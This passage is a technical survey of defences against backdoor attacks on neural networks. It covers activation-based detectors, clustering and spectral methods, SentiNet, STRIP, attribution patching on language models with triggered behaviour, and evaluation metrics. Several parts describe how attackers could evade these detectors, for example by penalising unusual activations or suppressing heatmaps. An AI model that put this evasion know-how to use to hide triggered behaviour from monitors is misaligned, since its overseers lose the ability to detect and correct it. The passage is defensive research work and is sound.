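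Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, deal with this by shrinkage. They mix the estimated covariance S with a matrix that gives every direction the same variance:

Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (tr(S)/m) I

Here m is the number of activations, tr(S)/m is their average variance, I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two directions have estimated variances of 0.01 and 1.99. With β = 0.1, the estimates become 0.109 and 1.891, so a change of 1 in the first direction adds about 9 to the score instead of 100.

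Shrinkage keeps clean images from getting very high scores, but it also weakens the signal from a neuron that responds only to the trigger, because that neuron's variance on trusted images is truly small. The detector can't distinguish a small true variance from a badly estimated one. Some shrinkage is still unavoidable if a neuron never fires on any trusted image, because its estimated variance is then zero and the matrix has no inverse without shrinkage.

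### Detection as a hypothesis test

Xian and colleagues assume a defender who receives a finished network and cannot see its training data. The defender has a small set of clean images, 1,000 by default, and reads the activations just after the last convolutional layer. A mechanistic anomaly detector in online detection is in nearly the same position.

They describe each decision as a statistical test. Let T(X) be whatever the detector computes from a new image X, and let S now be a random clean image.

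- H₀: T(X) has the same distribution as T(S).
- H₁: T(X) does not have that distribution.

The alternative H₁ doesn't refer to the backdoor, because the defender doesn't know how triggered images are distributed. Without further assumptions, the defender can limit false alarms but can't guarantee that such a test will catch a given share of triggered images.

To do this, Xian and colleagues borrow a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that gives guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. The defender scores n clean images and sets the threshold λ where the share of clean scores at or below λ is

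1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

If new clean images come from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root is a safety margin for the limited number of clean images.

The margin is large for small samples, at about 0.043 when n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. A defender who wants at most 5% false alarms must therefore set the threshold above about 993 of the 1,000 clean scores, rather than 950. A 1% limit would require about 18,400 clean images. When there are fewer images than the guarantee requires, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the highest clean score.

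The guarantee also assumes that the clean scores are independent. This doesn't strictly hold in the method Xian and colleagues describe, because the same images provide the mean, the covariance and the threshold. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a dataset of German traffic signs), the measured false-alarm rates still matched the bound. The guarantee no longer applies if the user's camera or lighting changes after the threshold is set.

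The guarantee works for any score, so Xian and colleagues also asked which score would catch the most triggered images. They answered the question for a simplified case with normally distributed clean data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed vector γ of known length. In this case, only one γ fits a classifier that meets the attacker's goal, so the defender can work out the trigger from the classifier. The best score is

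s(z) ∝ exp( zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ) )

The exponent simplifies to 2γᵀΣ⁻¹z minus a constant, so it depends on the input only along one direction. This is the ideal detector of the worked example, for which a shift of 6 was more than enough. Nobody can obtain γ from a real deep network this way, so Xian and colleagues drop the term with γ and keep the distance from the clean mean, with shrinkage. They use a single mean for all classes.

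They tested this detector on ResNet-18 networks with clean accuracy above 93%. BadNets had an attack success rate above 98%. The table compares their detector's AUROC with that of three others, each averaged over ten runs. It also includes WaNet, the warping attack, for contrast.

| | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | BadNets, GTSRB | WaNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
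| Euclidean distance between activations | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Mean absolute deviation of activations | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| STRIP | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

STRIP, which doesn't read activations, blends the new image with various clean ones and checks whether the network keeps giving the same answer, as it does when a patch outweighs everything else in the picture. On BadNets, STRIP does as well as the Mahalanobis distance, and plain Euclidean distance is at most 0.02 behind. Covariance estimation and shrinkage therefore make almost no measurable difference on BadNets, although they matter a great deal on WaNet. The patch evidently moves the activations so far that even a poor measure of distance can detect the change.

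### Finding poisoned images by clustering

Two older methods search activations for signs of patches without using a trusted set. They address a different problem, in which a user trains a network on images from sources that may include an attacker and wants to find and discard the poisoned images.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argued that a poisoned image and a normal image of the attacker's class get the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should be visible in the activations. ARC's proposal, four years later, rests on much the same idea. Their method, Activation Clustering, has these steps:

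1. Train the network on the untrusted images.
2. Run it on the same images and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class, and reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until nothing changes.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

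The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether a class was poisoned. The simplest compares cluster sizes. Clean classes tended to split evenly (70 to 30 at worst), while in a poisoned class one cluster held almost exactly the poisoned share. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes usually scored at least 0.15 and clean ones at most 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

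The most reliable way to check a suspicious cluster was to train a new network without it and then use that network to classify the removed images. If the network gives most of them their existing label, the cluster is clean. If it puts most of them in another class, they are probably images from that class with a false label. Chen and colleagues divided the number of images classified under their existing label by the number classified under the most common other class. The ratio was at least 3.5 for clean clusters and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones, so a threshold of 1 separated them.

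Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a pattern of inverted pixels in the corner and an all-to-all rule. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, while clustering the raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly. In the raw pixels, the patch is only a few dots among many strokes of varying shape. On Gu and colleagues' stop-sign attack, the method made no errors when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned. At 10% or less, Chen and colleagues couldn't get the network to learn the backdoor.

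Clustering also worked on a varied class, which might have split by digit instead of into clean and poisoned images. When sevens, eights and nines were merged into a single class and poisoned with fours, fives and sixes, clustering sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. This may be because the network never had to learn to tell a seven from an eight, and because the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their true classes in a plot of the activations.

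This result complicates the view that the patch causes a single shift in activations. A patched stop sign differs from a real speed-limit sign because the network responds to the patch and still responds to the stop sign. A Mahalanobis detector with class means can measure distance to the closest mean or to the mean of the class the network predicted. The closest mean might be the "stop" mean, which would leave only the effect of the patch. Distance to the predicted class's mean would include both responses and should usually be larger. Chen and colleagues compared only activations with the same label, so their method benefited from both responses.

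They also thought the method would be hard to evade for an attacker who controls only the data, because he would have to make poisoned images resemble the target class inside a network whose design and training he doesn't know. But an attacker who runs the training, as in BadNets, can add a penalty for unusual activations. Keenan and colleagues regard this as the common weakness of all detectors that read activations.

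### Finding the direction of the patch

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the patch moves the activations. They also train a network on the untrusted data and sort the activations by class. For each class, they subtract the mean activation R̄ and find the direction v along which the activations vary most (the top singular vector). The score of image x_i, with activations R(x_i), is

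τ_i = ( (R(x_i) − R̄) · v )²

If the user expects at most ε poisoned images per class, the method removes the 1.5ε images with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

This works if the patch causes more variation than anything else in the class. Let ε now be the poisoned share of the class, and Δ the difference between the mean activations of poisoned and clean images. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the direction of Δ. Tran and colleagues proved that v is close enough to that direction to separate the groups, up to a small error, whenever

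‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If σ = 1, a shift of 7.7 is enough at ε = 10%, but at 1% the guarantee requires 24.5. A detector with a trusted set doesn't have this problem, because it takes its mean and covariance from clean images and can score a single triggered image on its own.

One experiment added 500 patched planes to the 5,000 birds in CIFAR-10. The largest singular value of the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding patched cars to the cat class nearly doubled its largest singular value, from 1,017 to 1,884. Clean and poisoned images overlapped on simpler statistics, such as the length of the activation vector, and the method also failed on raw pixels.

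Tran and colleagues used a ResNet, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger and 250 or 500 poisoned images in the target class. The removal step left no poisoned images in 9 of the 16 runs in their main results. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within a percentage point of the rate at which a clean network made the same mistake.

Poisoned images were left behind mostly in runs where the network had learned the trigger less well. Among the eight runs with 250 poisoned images, four had attack success rates between 74% and 90%, and they left 57, 24, 10 and 7 poisoned images. The four with rates above 97% left none. A patch that hardly influences the label also changes the activations little, which may be why *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports poor separation for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Tran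 and colleagues needed 500 poisoned images rather than 250 before the network reliably learned their two single-pixel examples.

### Why cleaning results don't carry over to run time

Xian and colleagues point out that methods for cleaning a training set have an advantage over detection at run time, because the data already include poisoned images. Both older methods use this, one by looking for the second cluster and the other by looking for the direction that the poisoned images create. They resemble offline detection, except that the network has also trained on the images they examine. The usual measure of success also differs. A cleaning method can leave a few poisoned images behind without harm if the retrained network no longer learns the trigger, whereas at run time every missed image results in a wrong answer.

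Recent results show that cleaning can also be the harder task. In a September preprint, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods on a white 3 × 3 patch near the bottom right corner, with an all-to-one rule. The methods read the activations of the last block of a small three-block residual network. The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10. The third column follows from the class sizes. Each class has 5,000 images, so poisoning 10% of the training set moves another 5,000 into the attacker's class.

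| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Poisoned share of the attacker's class | Spectral Signatures, AUROC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 96.5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 97.2% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the backdoor works best and both methods fail. Clustering fails because of a rule Tamang added to avoid false alarms, which counts the smaller cluster as poisoned only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. At this poisoning rate half the class is poisoned, so the smaller cluster is always too large to count. Tamang checked that the method had flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. Chen and colleagues' test with a newly trained network has no such limit, but they didn't try it with half a class poisoned.

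The spectral score fails because poisoned images pull the class mean towards themselves. Along the direction of Δ, clean images lie at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the mean and poisoned ones at (1 − ε)‖Δ‖. When ε is 9%, the poisoned images are about ten times as far away as the clean ones. At 33% they are only about twice as far, and at 50% both groups are equally far away, so squared distance can't be used to distinguish them even if their activations are perfectly separate. A detector that took its mean from trusted images would not be affected.

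Poisoning rates are also easy to misread. Tran and colleagues give the number of poisoned images as a percentage of one class, so their 10% means 500 images, or about 1% of CIFAR-10. That rate corresponds to the first row of Tamang's table, not the last.

On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with two classes, both methods did better at the same three poisoning rates. Clustering flagged at least 99.5% of the poisoned images, and the AUROC of the spectral score fell only from 0.986 to 0.894 as the poisoning rate rose. The attacker's class makes up a larger share of this dataset, so the poisoned images stayed in the minority. Tamang also ran both methods on clean data. Clustering raised no false alarms on the X-rays, but in two of the five runs on CIFAR-10 it flagged about 3% of the images, for reasons that remain unexplained.

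*NCCR* (2025) reports much higher scores for Activation Clustering with a larger network, ResNet-34. On BadNets, Activation Clustering scored 0.9915 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9991 on GTSRB, where 1 is perfect, and on the blended-picture trigger it scored 0.9874 and 0.9982. STRIP scored 0.9884 and 0.9798 on BadNets, but only 0.7416 and 0.7064 on the blended picture. As in Xian and colleagues' tests, a method that reads activations and one that uses only the network's outputs score similarly on the patch.

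## Why do detectors that use attribution flag them too?

A patch trigger shifts a network's activations and also decides the label, which a detector can test for directly, as STRIP does. Attribution methods trace an output to what produced it, which may be regions of the image, components inside the network, or other images that the network processes in the same way. A patch should stand out in each case, because the region responsible for the label is a small corner of the image, the components responsible are ones the network barely uses on clean images, and no trusted image gets its label in the same way.

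### Tracing the label to a region of the picture

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, presented a detector that cuts out the most influential region of a picture, pastes it onto other pictures and checks whether the label follows. Zhou and colleagues' later cut-and-paste test rests on the same idea. SentiNet has these steps:

1. Compute a heatmap of the regions that raised the score of the network's answer, and keep the parts above 15% of its maximum.
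2. Divide the picture into segments, classify each one, and note the two most confident answers that differ from the original. Compute heatmaps for these answers too and subtract them, so that the real object doesn't count as part of the suspicious region.
3. Paste the suspicious region onto 100 clean pictures, and count how many now get the label of the original picture.
4. Paste the same shape filled with random noise, and record the network's average confidence.
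5. Compare both numbers with those for clean pictures.

The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method for explaining the answers of convolutional networks. Let A^k be the grid of outputs that filter k gives across the picture, and α_k the average gradient of the class's score with respect to that grid. The heatmap is

φ( Σ_k α_k A^k )

Suppose a filter for the patch outputs 4 in the bottom corner and has a weight α of 2.5 for "speed limit", while a filter for red octagons outputs 3 in the middle and has a weight of 0.2. The heatmap is 10 in the corner and 0.6 in the middle. The cut-off is 15% of 10, or 1.5, so only the corner remains.

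The noise in step 4 controls for the size of the region. A large region changes labels by covering the object underneath, but noise of the same shape would also cover the object and lower the network's confidence. A small patch changes many labels in step 3, while noise in its place leaves the confidence high. SentiNet plots the two numbers for clean pictures, fits a curve along the outer edge of the points, and flags any new picture that lies too far beyond it. It needs no examples of attacks, and a mechanistic anomaly detector must also work without them.

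Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on a face-recognition network with a trojan trigger, a square pattern that an attacker had optimized to excite chosen neurons. The trigger fooled the network on 368 of 400 photographs. SentiNet caught 365 of these and flagged only one of 400 clean photographs. It did much worse on the traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues had backdoored. The flower sticker fooled that network on 134 of 145 stop signs. SentiNet caught 114 of these (85%) and also flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs (13%).

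The sticker and the trojan trigger each worked on 92% of pictures, so the difference probably comes from how well SentiNet located them. Chou and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps were too coarse. Grad-CAM read them from a 12 × 12 grid in the traffic-sign network, compared with 16 × 16 in the face network. The region it selected on the traffic signs probably included parts of the sign as well as the flower.

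An attacker might try to design a patch that controls the label without appearing in the heatmap. Chou and colleagues tried this with adversarial patches, which fool an ordinary network that has no backdoor. The more they suppressed the heatmap, the less often the patch fooled the network, and the best compromise did both on only about 10% of pictures. This is some evidence that the heatmap shows what makes a patch work. But the network in this test was fixed, while a backdoor attacker can also change the weights, for example by training the network to react to the noise used in step 4. Chou and colleagues answer that the defender can choose the filling after receiving the network.

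SentiNet flags any small region that controls the label, whether or not someone planted it. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial patches that fooled an ordinary network. It takes about 2.5 seconds per picture, mostly to divide the picture into segments.

### Blending the picture with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends a new picture with each of N clean ones and runs the network on the blends, without searching for a region. The network should give different or uncertain answers when a clean cat is blended with a truck and then with a frog. It should give the attacker's label for every blend of a patched cat, although this doesn't show where the patch is.

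The score is the average entropy of the network's answers:

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_{n,i} log₂ y_{n,i}

Here y_{n,i} is the probability the network gives class i on blend n. The entropy for one blend is 0 if a single class gets all the probability, and about 3.3 if ten classes are equally likely. A low average entropy across the blends is a sign that the input contains a trigger.

The formula for H measures how unsure the network is about each blend, which differs slightly from Gao and colleagues' description of H as the randomness of the predicted classes. A network that confidently classified one blend as a 3 and the next as a 5 would score close to 0, even though its answers changed. This may be why clean pictures in their tests averaged only about 0.19 on MNIST, where blended digits can still look like clear digits, but about 1 on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes.

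The defender sets the threshold from clean pictures alone. Gao and colleagues assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution, estimate its mean and standard deviation, and use the value below which 1% of clean scores should fall. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures in each case, with 100 blends per picture.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean entropy, clean pictures | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Triggered pictures missed |
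|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square of nine pixels | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart as large as the picture | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports an overall miss rate below 1% at this threshold. The exception is the nine-pixel square, a typical patch trigger, for which the defender would have to accept 3% false alarms to miss fewer than 1% of the triggered pictures. With the small trigger on CIFAR-10, every clean picture scored at least 0.029, while every triggered picture scored below 0.00000001.

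The method works only if the network still responds to the patch after blending, which may fade it. For the checkerboard filter in the earlier example, a half-strength patch on a black background would give 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which φ turns into 0, so the trigger would stop working. The near-perfect results suggest that trained networks usually tolerate more fading than that filter would.

STRIP also depends on the patch overriding every other object in the picture. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in which the trigger was meant to work on only seven of the ten classes. The network classified 98.2% of triggered pictures from those classes as horses, but only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. As a group, triggered pictures still scored differently from clean ones, but Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP appears ineffective here for a defender who has no triggered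 pictures to compare. An all-to-all rule should cause the same difficulty, because the attacker's label then changes with the object in the picture.

The test takes little compute and requires no access to the weights. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that the network needed for the picture. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends STRIP to several kinds of input, still using only changes in the output.

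### Tracing the output to components inside the network

To find out how much one component contributed to an output, a researcher can replace its activation with a neutral value, such as its average over trusted inputs, and run the network again. This requires a new run for every component. EleutherAI built detectors on attribution patching, a faster approximation by the researcher Neel Nanda. If a is the component's activation, a′ the replacement, and S a score computed from the output, the component's effect is roughly

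(a − a′) · ∂S/∂a

that is, the change in the activation times the gradient of the score. One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass all the gradients, so the cost hardly grows with the number of components. The detector collects the effects in a vector, does the same for trusted inputs, and scores the new vector as an outlier, for example by its Mahalanobis distance.

The stop sign in the earlier example shows why a patch should stand out. The patch raised one number in the last hidden layer from 0 to 4, and that number had a weight of 2.5 for "speed limit" and −0.5 for "stop". Let S be the "speed limit" score minus the "stop" score, which is 12 − 7 = 5 for the patched sign. The gradient of S with respect to the number the patch raised is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, so that number's effect on S is 4 × 3 = 12. Without the patch, S would be 5 − 12 = −7, and the network would answer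 "stop". On trusted pictures, both the number and its effect stay near 0.

In this layer, though, attribution gives the detector no information beyond what is in the activations. The gradient of S is the same for every picture, so each effect is the activation's difference from its mean multiplied by a fixed number. The covariance matrix scales to match, so the Mahalanobis distance stays the same unless some gradients are zero or the detector uses shrinkage. Attribution can make a difference in earlier layers, where the gradient depends on the picture. There it can screen out unusual activations that don't affect the output, such as a response to odd lighting. It can also be wrong, because a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose S is φ(h − 1), with h = 0 in the current picture and h = 4 as the replacement. The gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but the replacement would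 raise S by 3.

EleutherAI's first report did not test patched image classifiers, so it has no scores comparing activations and effects on a patch trigger. Its only test on pictures used adversarial images. Its main experiments used language models that had learned to answer questions either accurately or by an unreliable rule, depending on a name in the prompt. For these models, EleutherAI estimated how much each attention head, a component that moves information between words, affected the choice between "Yes" and "No". The best detectors based on these effects alone had an average AUROC of 0.85 online and 0.86 offline. The best overall scores, 0.87 and 0.94, came from detectors that used activations. Combining the two kinds of information did not help much. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat methods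 that used only activations.

Activations were better on average, with one clear exception. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.57 with activations and 0.91 with effects. The two approaches can evidently detect different things.

The detectors measured only attention heads, which may have limited how well the effects worked. In a separate analysis, EleutherAI replaced activations from an accurate prompt with those from an otherwise identical unreliable one. For several datasets, a connection between the last two feed-forward layers appeared to play a large part in the model's change in behavior, and the detectors could not have found it. A detector can't use this analysis because it requires known examples of the anomaly. For a patch trigger, though, a researcher could easily produce such pairs by adding the patch to clean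 pictures.

### Tracing the output to trusted pictures

Keenan and colleagues attribute the network's answer to other examples. They start from influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Because the defender has no training data, they use the trusted set instead, and the detector raises an alarm if no trusted picture can account for the answer.

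The detector changes the network's weights slightly, many times, and records each picture's loss at every setting. The network uses weights that detect wings to classify two pictures of planes, so a change that damages those weights raises both losses. If a patch makes the network classify a cat as a plane, that classification depends on other weights, and the cat picture's loss should move independently of the other two.

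| Weight setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with trusted plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on trusted plane | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Loss on new, clean plane | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Loss on patched cat, with the label "plane" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The new picture has no true label, so the detector computes the loss against the label that the network gave it with the original weights. For the patched cat, the detector therefore measures how strongly the network predicts "plane", which is the behaviour the patch triggers.

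The basic score is the covariance between the new picture's loss and each trusted picture's loss, combined over the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues usually replace the covariance with the correlation, because losses on anomalous pictures tend to vary more when the weights change, and this extra variation can dominate the covariance. They also tried the concordance correlation, which is lower if two losses differ in their average level or spread, even if they rise and fall together.

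For image classifiers, averaging over the whole trusted set can hide the signal. Suppose there are ten classes, and a clean plane has a correlation of 0.6 with trusted planes and 0.1 with every other class. Its average is 0.15. A patched picture with a correlation of 0.15 with every class has the same average. Keenan and colleagues therefore also compute the average within each class and keep the highest:

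score(x) = max over c of [ mean of corr(ℓ_x, ℓ_z) over trusted pictures z in class c ]

This gives 0.6 for the clean plane and 0.15 for the patched picture. A low score signals an anomaly.

Pictures can also be correlated just because they have the same label. For example, lowering the final layer's offset for "plane" raises the loss on both real planes and the patched cat. Keenan and colleagues' offline method, which compares all the test pictures with each other and with the trusted set, removes this effect by ignoring pairs that the network puts in the same class. The online score doesn't correct for it, so a patched picture may correlate with trusted pictures of the attacker's class even if it shares no visual features with them.

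### How the detector changes the weights

Random changes of equal size in every direction could easily wreck the network. Keenan and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which wanders among nearby weights that still work on trusted pictures. Each step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [ (nβ/m) ∇L_B(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*) ] + √ε η_t

The term with ∇L_B, the gradient of the loss on a batch of m of the n trusted pictures, moves the weights towards a lower loss. The term with γ pulls them back towards the trained weights w*, and η_t is random noise. The step size is ε, and β controls how much the loss counts. In practice, Keenan and colleagues use a variant that adapts the step size to each weight.

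They split the trusted pictures into two groups, one to guide these steps and one to compare with the test pictures, so that the comparison is independent of the sampling. On CIFAR-10, each group had 2,500 pictures. They took 2,000 steps with γ = 10,000, discarded the first 250, and recorded the losses at the remaining 1,750 settings. On its own, this γ gives each weight a normal distribution around its trained value with a standard deviation of 0.01, which the loss then narrows.

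Far fewer trusted pictures and weight settings are often enough. Keenan and colleagues varied both numbers on a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a picture blended over the whole image. With only 50 trusted pictures for comparison, the class-wise score still had an AUROC of 0.988. Results were unstable with fewer than 100 weight settings and became stable at about 250.

Keenan and colleagues also tested contaminated trusted sets on the same network. When 5% of the trusted pictures carried the trigger, the AUROC of the class-wise score fell from 0.997 to 0.878, because some trusted pictures now accounted for the triggered ones. When the 5% carried WaNet's warping instead, the AUROC stayed at 0.997. They attribute this to the second trigger's different mechanism. But if the network had learned only the blended trigger, it presumably processed warped pictures much like ordinary ones, so we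 can learn little from this test about contamination with a second working backdoor.

This detector's main drawback is speed. It runs every picture, including the trusted ones, through the network once for each weight setting instead of just once. On an H100 graphics processor, Keenan and colleagues processed 12,000 pictures in about 25 minutes, or roughly 120 milliseconds each. STRIP took 3 milliseconds per picture with 100 blends. Cutting the number of weight settings to 250 would reduce the detector's time to about 15 milliseconds per picture.

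Those averages come from a large batch of pictures that share one sampling run. A defender who has to judge pictures one at a time would need to store the changed weights or repeat the run for each picture. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that uses activations and takes little compute, with a threshold low enough to catch most anomalies, then applying their own method only to the pictures it flags.

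### Do backdoors use flat directions of the loss?

Keenan and colleagues explain why the losses should move independently with an argument about the shape of the loss around the trained weights. For small changes in the weights, the covariance of the losses on pictures x and z is approximately

Cov(ℓ_x, ℓ_z) ≈ g_xᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g_z

Here g_x and g_z are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on trusted pictures. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalue λ_i measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. If g_{x,i} is the part of the gradient g_x that lies along direction i, the covariance becomes a sum:

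Cov(ℓ_x, ℓ_z) ≈ Σ_i g_{x,i} g_{z,i} / (βλ_i + γ)

A direction adds to the sum only if both gradients have a part along it.

Moving the weights in a sharp direction (one with a large λ_i) changes the network's answers on clean pictures. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor that relied on such directions would damage clean accuracy, and the owner would probably notice. A hidden backdoor must therefore mostly use flat directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the answers on clean pictures. If the gradients of triggered pictures lie in flat directions and those of trusted pictures lie in sharp ones, the sum is close to zero.

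This argument applies exactly to a neuron that responds only to the patch. Its activation is zero on clean pictures, so changing the weight from it to the attacker's class doesn't affect the trusted loss, which is therefore flat in that direction. On a patched picture, the loss does depend on that weight.

Real gradients don't separate completely, and even a small overlap matters because the formula gives flat directions more weight. Suppose one sharp direction has a weight 1/(βλ + γ) of 0.1 and one flat direction has a weight of 1. If the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and the patched one is (0, 1), their correlation is 0. If they are instead (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), the correlation rises to 0.59.

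Keenan and colleagues therefore derived a condition that allows for overlap. Let R be the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and triggered ones, and let A be the ratio of triggered to clean gradient energy. The energy is the sum of the squared parts of a gradient after scaling the gradient to length 1, with the same weights on each direction as in the covariance. If the gradients agree in sign along every direction, detection works when

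R² · A > 1

Triggered pictures can satisfy this by sharing little with trusted ones, which raises R, or by having gradients that lie in flat directions, which raises A. The derivation treats the loss as a bowl around the trained weights. Keenan and colleagues note that this isn't strictly valid for neural networks, whose loss can be completely flat in some directions, and offer the analysis as geometric intuition.

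The argument is also less convincing for some label rules. Under an all-to-all rule, the loss on a triggered picture should depend on many of the weights that clean pictures use, because the network still needs them to recognize the object. Keenan and colleagues tested image backdoors only with a single target class.

The argument and the sharp loss surface that *BackdoorBench* measured for BadNets are compatible if they concern different pictures. H describes the loss on trusted pictures, and a direction that is flat for them can be steep for triggered ones, as in the patch neuron example. Keenan and colleagues also observed that changing the weights tended to raise the loss more on backdoored pictures than on clean ones. They suggest that backdoor mechanisms may be more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images.

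### A test on a small network

Computing the full Hessian is feasible only for very small networks, so Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on one with about 12,500 weights. They trained it on MNIST digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, first on clean pictures alone and then on a set with 2% of the pictures poisoned. The finished network had a clean accuracy of 93.5% and an attack success rate of 97.6%.

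They then sorted the eigenvectors of the Hessian from sharpest to flattest and counted how many it took to cover 90% of the gradient energy (the squared length of the gradient). It took 208 for clean pictures and 1,605 for triggered ones. The gradients of clean pictures also agreed in sign with those of trusted pictures more often than the gradients of triggered pictures did, especially in sharp directions. The change in weights between the two stages of training lay mostly in flat directions.

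These results support the argument, but the separation is far from complete. The 1,605 eigenvectors are the sharpest 13% of all directions, so the triggered gradients are flat only compared with the clean ones. R² · A was 1.15, just above the threshold of 1.

Training in two stages may also have contributed to the result. The second stage took a network that already classified clean digits and kept training it on them, so the changes that implemented the backdoor had to preserve accuracy on clean digits. In a BadNets attack, the network usually learns the digits and the trigger together, and the two may share more weights.

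The trigger in this test was random noise blended over the whole picture at 20% opacity, rather than a patch, so it could alter the response of almost every filter at every position. A patch alters responses only where a filter passes over it, and a network can respond to it with a few neurons that clean pictures never activate. If the argument is right, patched pictures should therefore be at least as easy to separate from clean ones. Keenan and colleagues didn't measure this, and they left BadNets out of their larger experiments because they couldn't reproduce its published attack success rates.

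## How much can a near-perfect score tell us?

Keenan and colleagues' larger experiments measure success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). Unlike the AUROC, the DER describes the result after someone has set a threshold and acted on it.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced the DER to compare methods that repair a backdoored network. A good repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and leaves clean accuracy (C-Acc) alone, so the formula combines the two:

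DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔC-Acc) + 1) / 2

Here ΔASR is the drop in the attack success rate and ΔC-Acc is the drop in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A repair scores 1 if it lowers the ASR from 1 to 0 without reducing clean accuracy, and 0 if it leaves the ASR unchanged and lowers a perfect classifier's clean accuracy from 1 to 0.

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for a possible trigger and retrains the network to ignore it, scored exactly 0.5 on five of the ten attacks that Zhu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, because it didn't lower the ASR at all. On all-to-one BadNets it scored 0.79, cutting the ASR from 93.8% to 0.9% but also clean accuracy from 91.8% to 57.2%. Few users would accept that loss of accuracy, but the DER weights a point of clean accuracy and a point of ASR equally.

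The highest possible DER is (starting ASR + 1)/2, because no defence can lower the ASR by more than its starting value. In the same tests, the all-to-all BadNets attack worked on 74.4% of triggered images, so the limit was 0.872, and Zhu and colleagues' own method scored 0.867. On Tiny ImageNet, an all-to-all attack worked on only 27.8% of images, so the limit was 0.639. A low DER can therefore mean that the attack was weak. This probably explains part of the low scores Keenan and colleagues found at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where their best online method averaged 0.63 and the strongest older defence averaged 0.59.

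The DER also doesn't depend on which label a triggered image gets when the attack fails. *BackdoorBench* therefore reports robust accuracy as well, the share of triggered images that receive their correct label. A detector that only rejects images can't raise this number, because rejected images get no label.

Most defences score so high on BadNets, a patch attack, that the DER hardly distinguishes them. *BackdoorBench* found high DERs on BadNets for most of the repair methods it tested. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests on all-to-one BadNets, plain retraining on a few clean images scored 0.953 and their improved version scored 0.961, where the highest possible score was 0.969. When the trigger was instead a picture blended over the whole image, the same two methods scored 0.573 and 0.959, so testing only on BadNets would have given almost no reason to prefer the improved version.

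### Who chooses the threshold?

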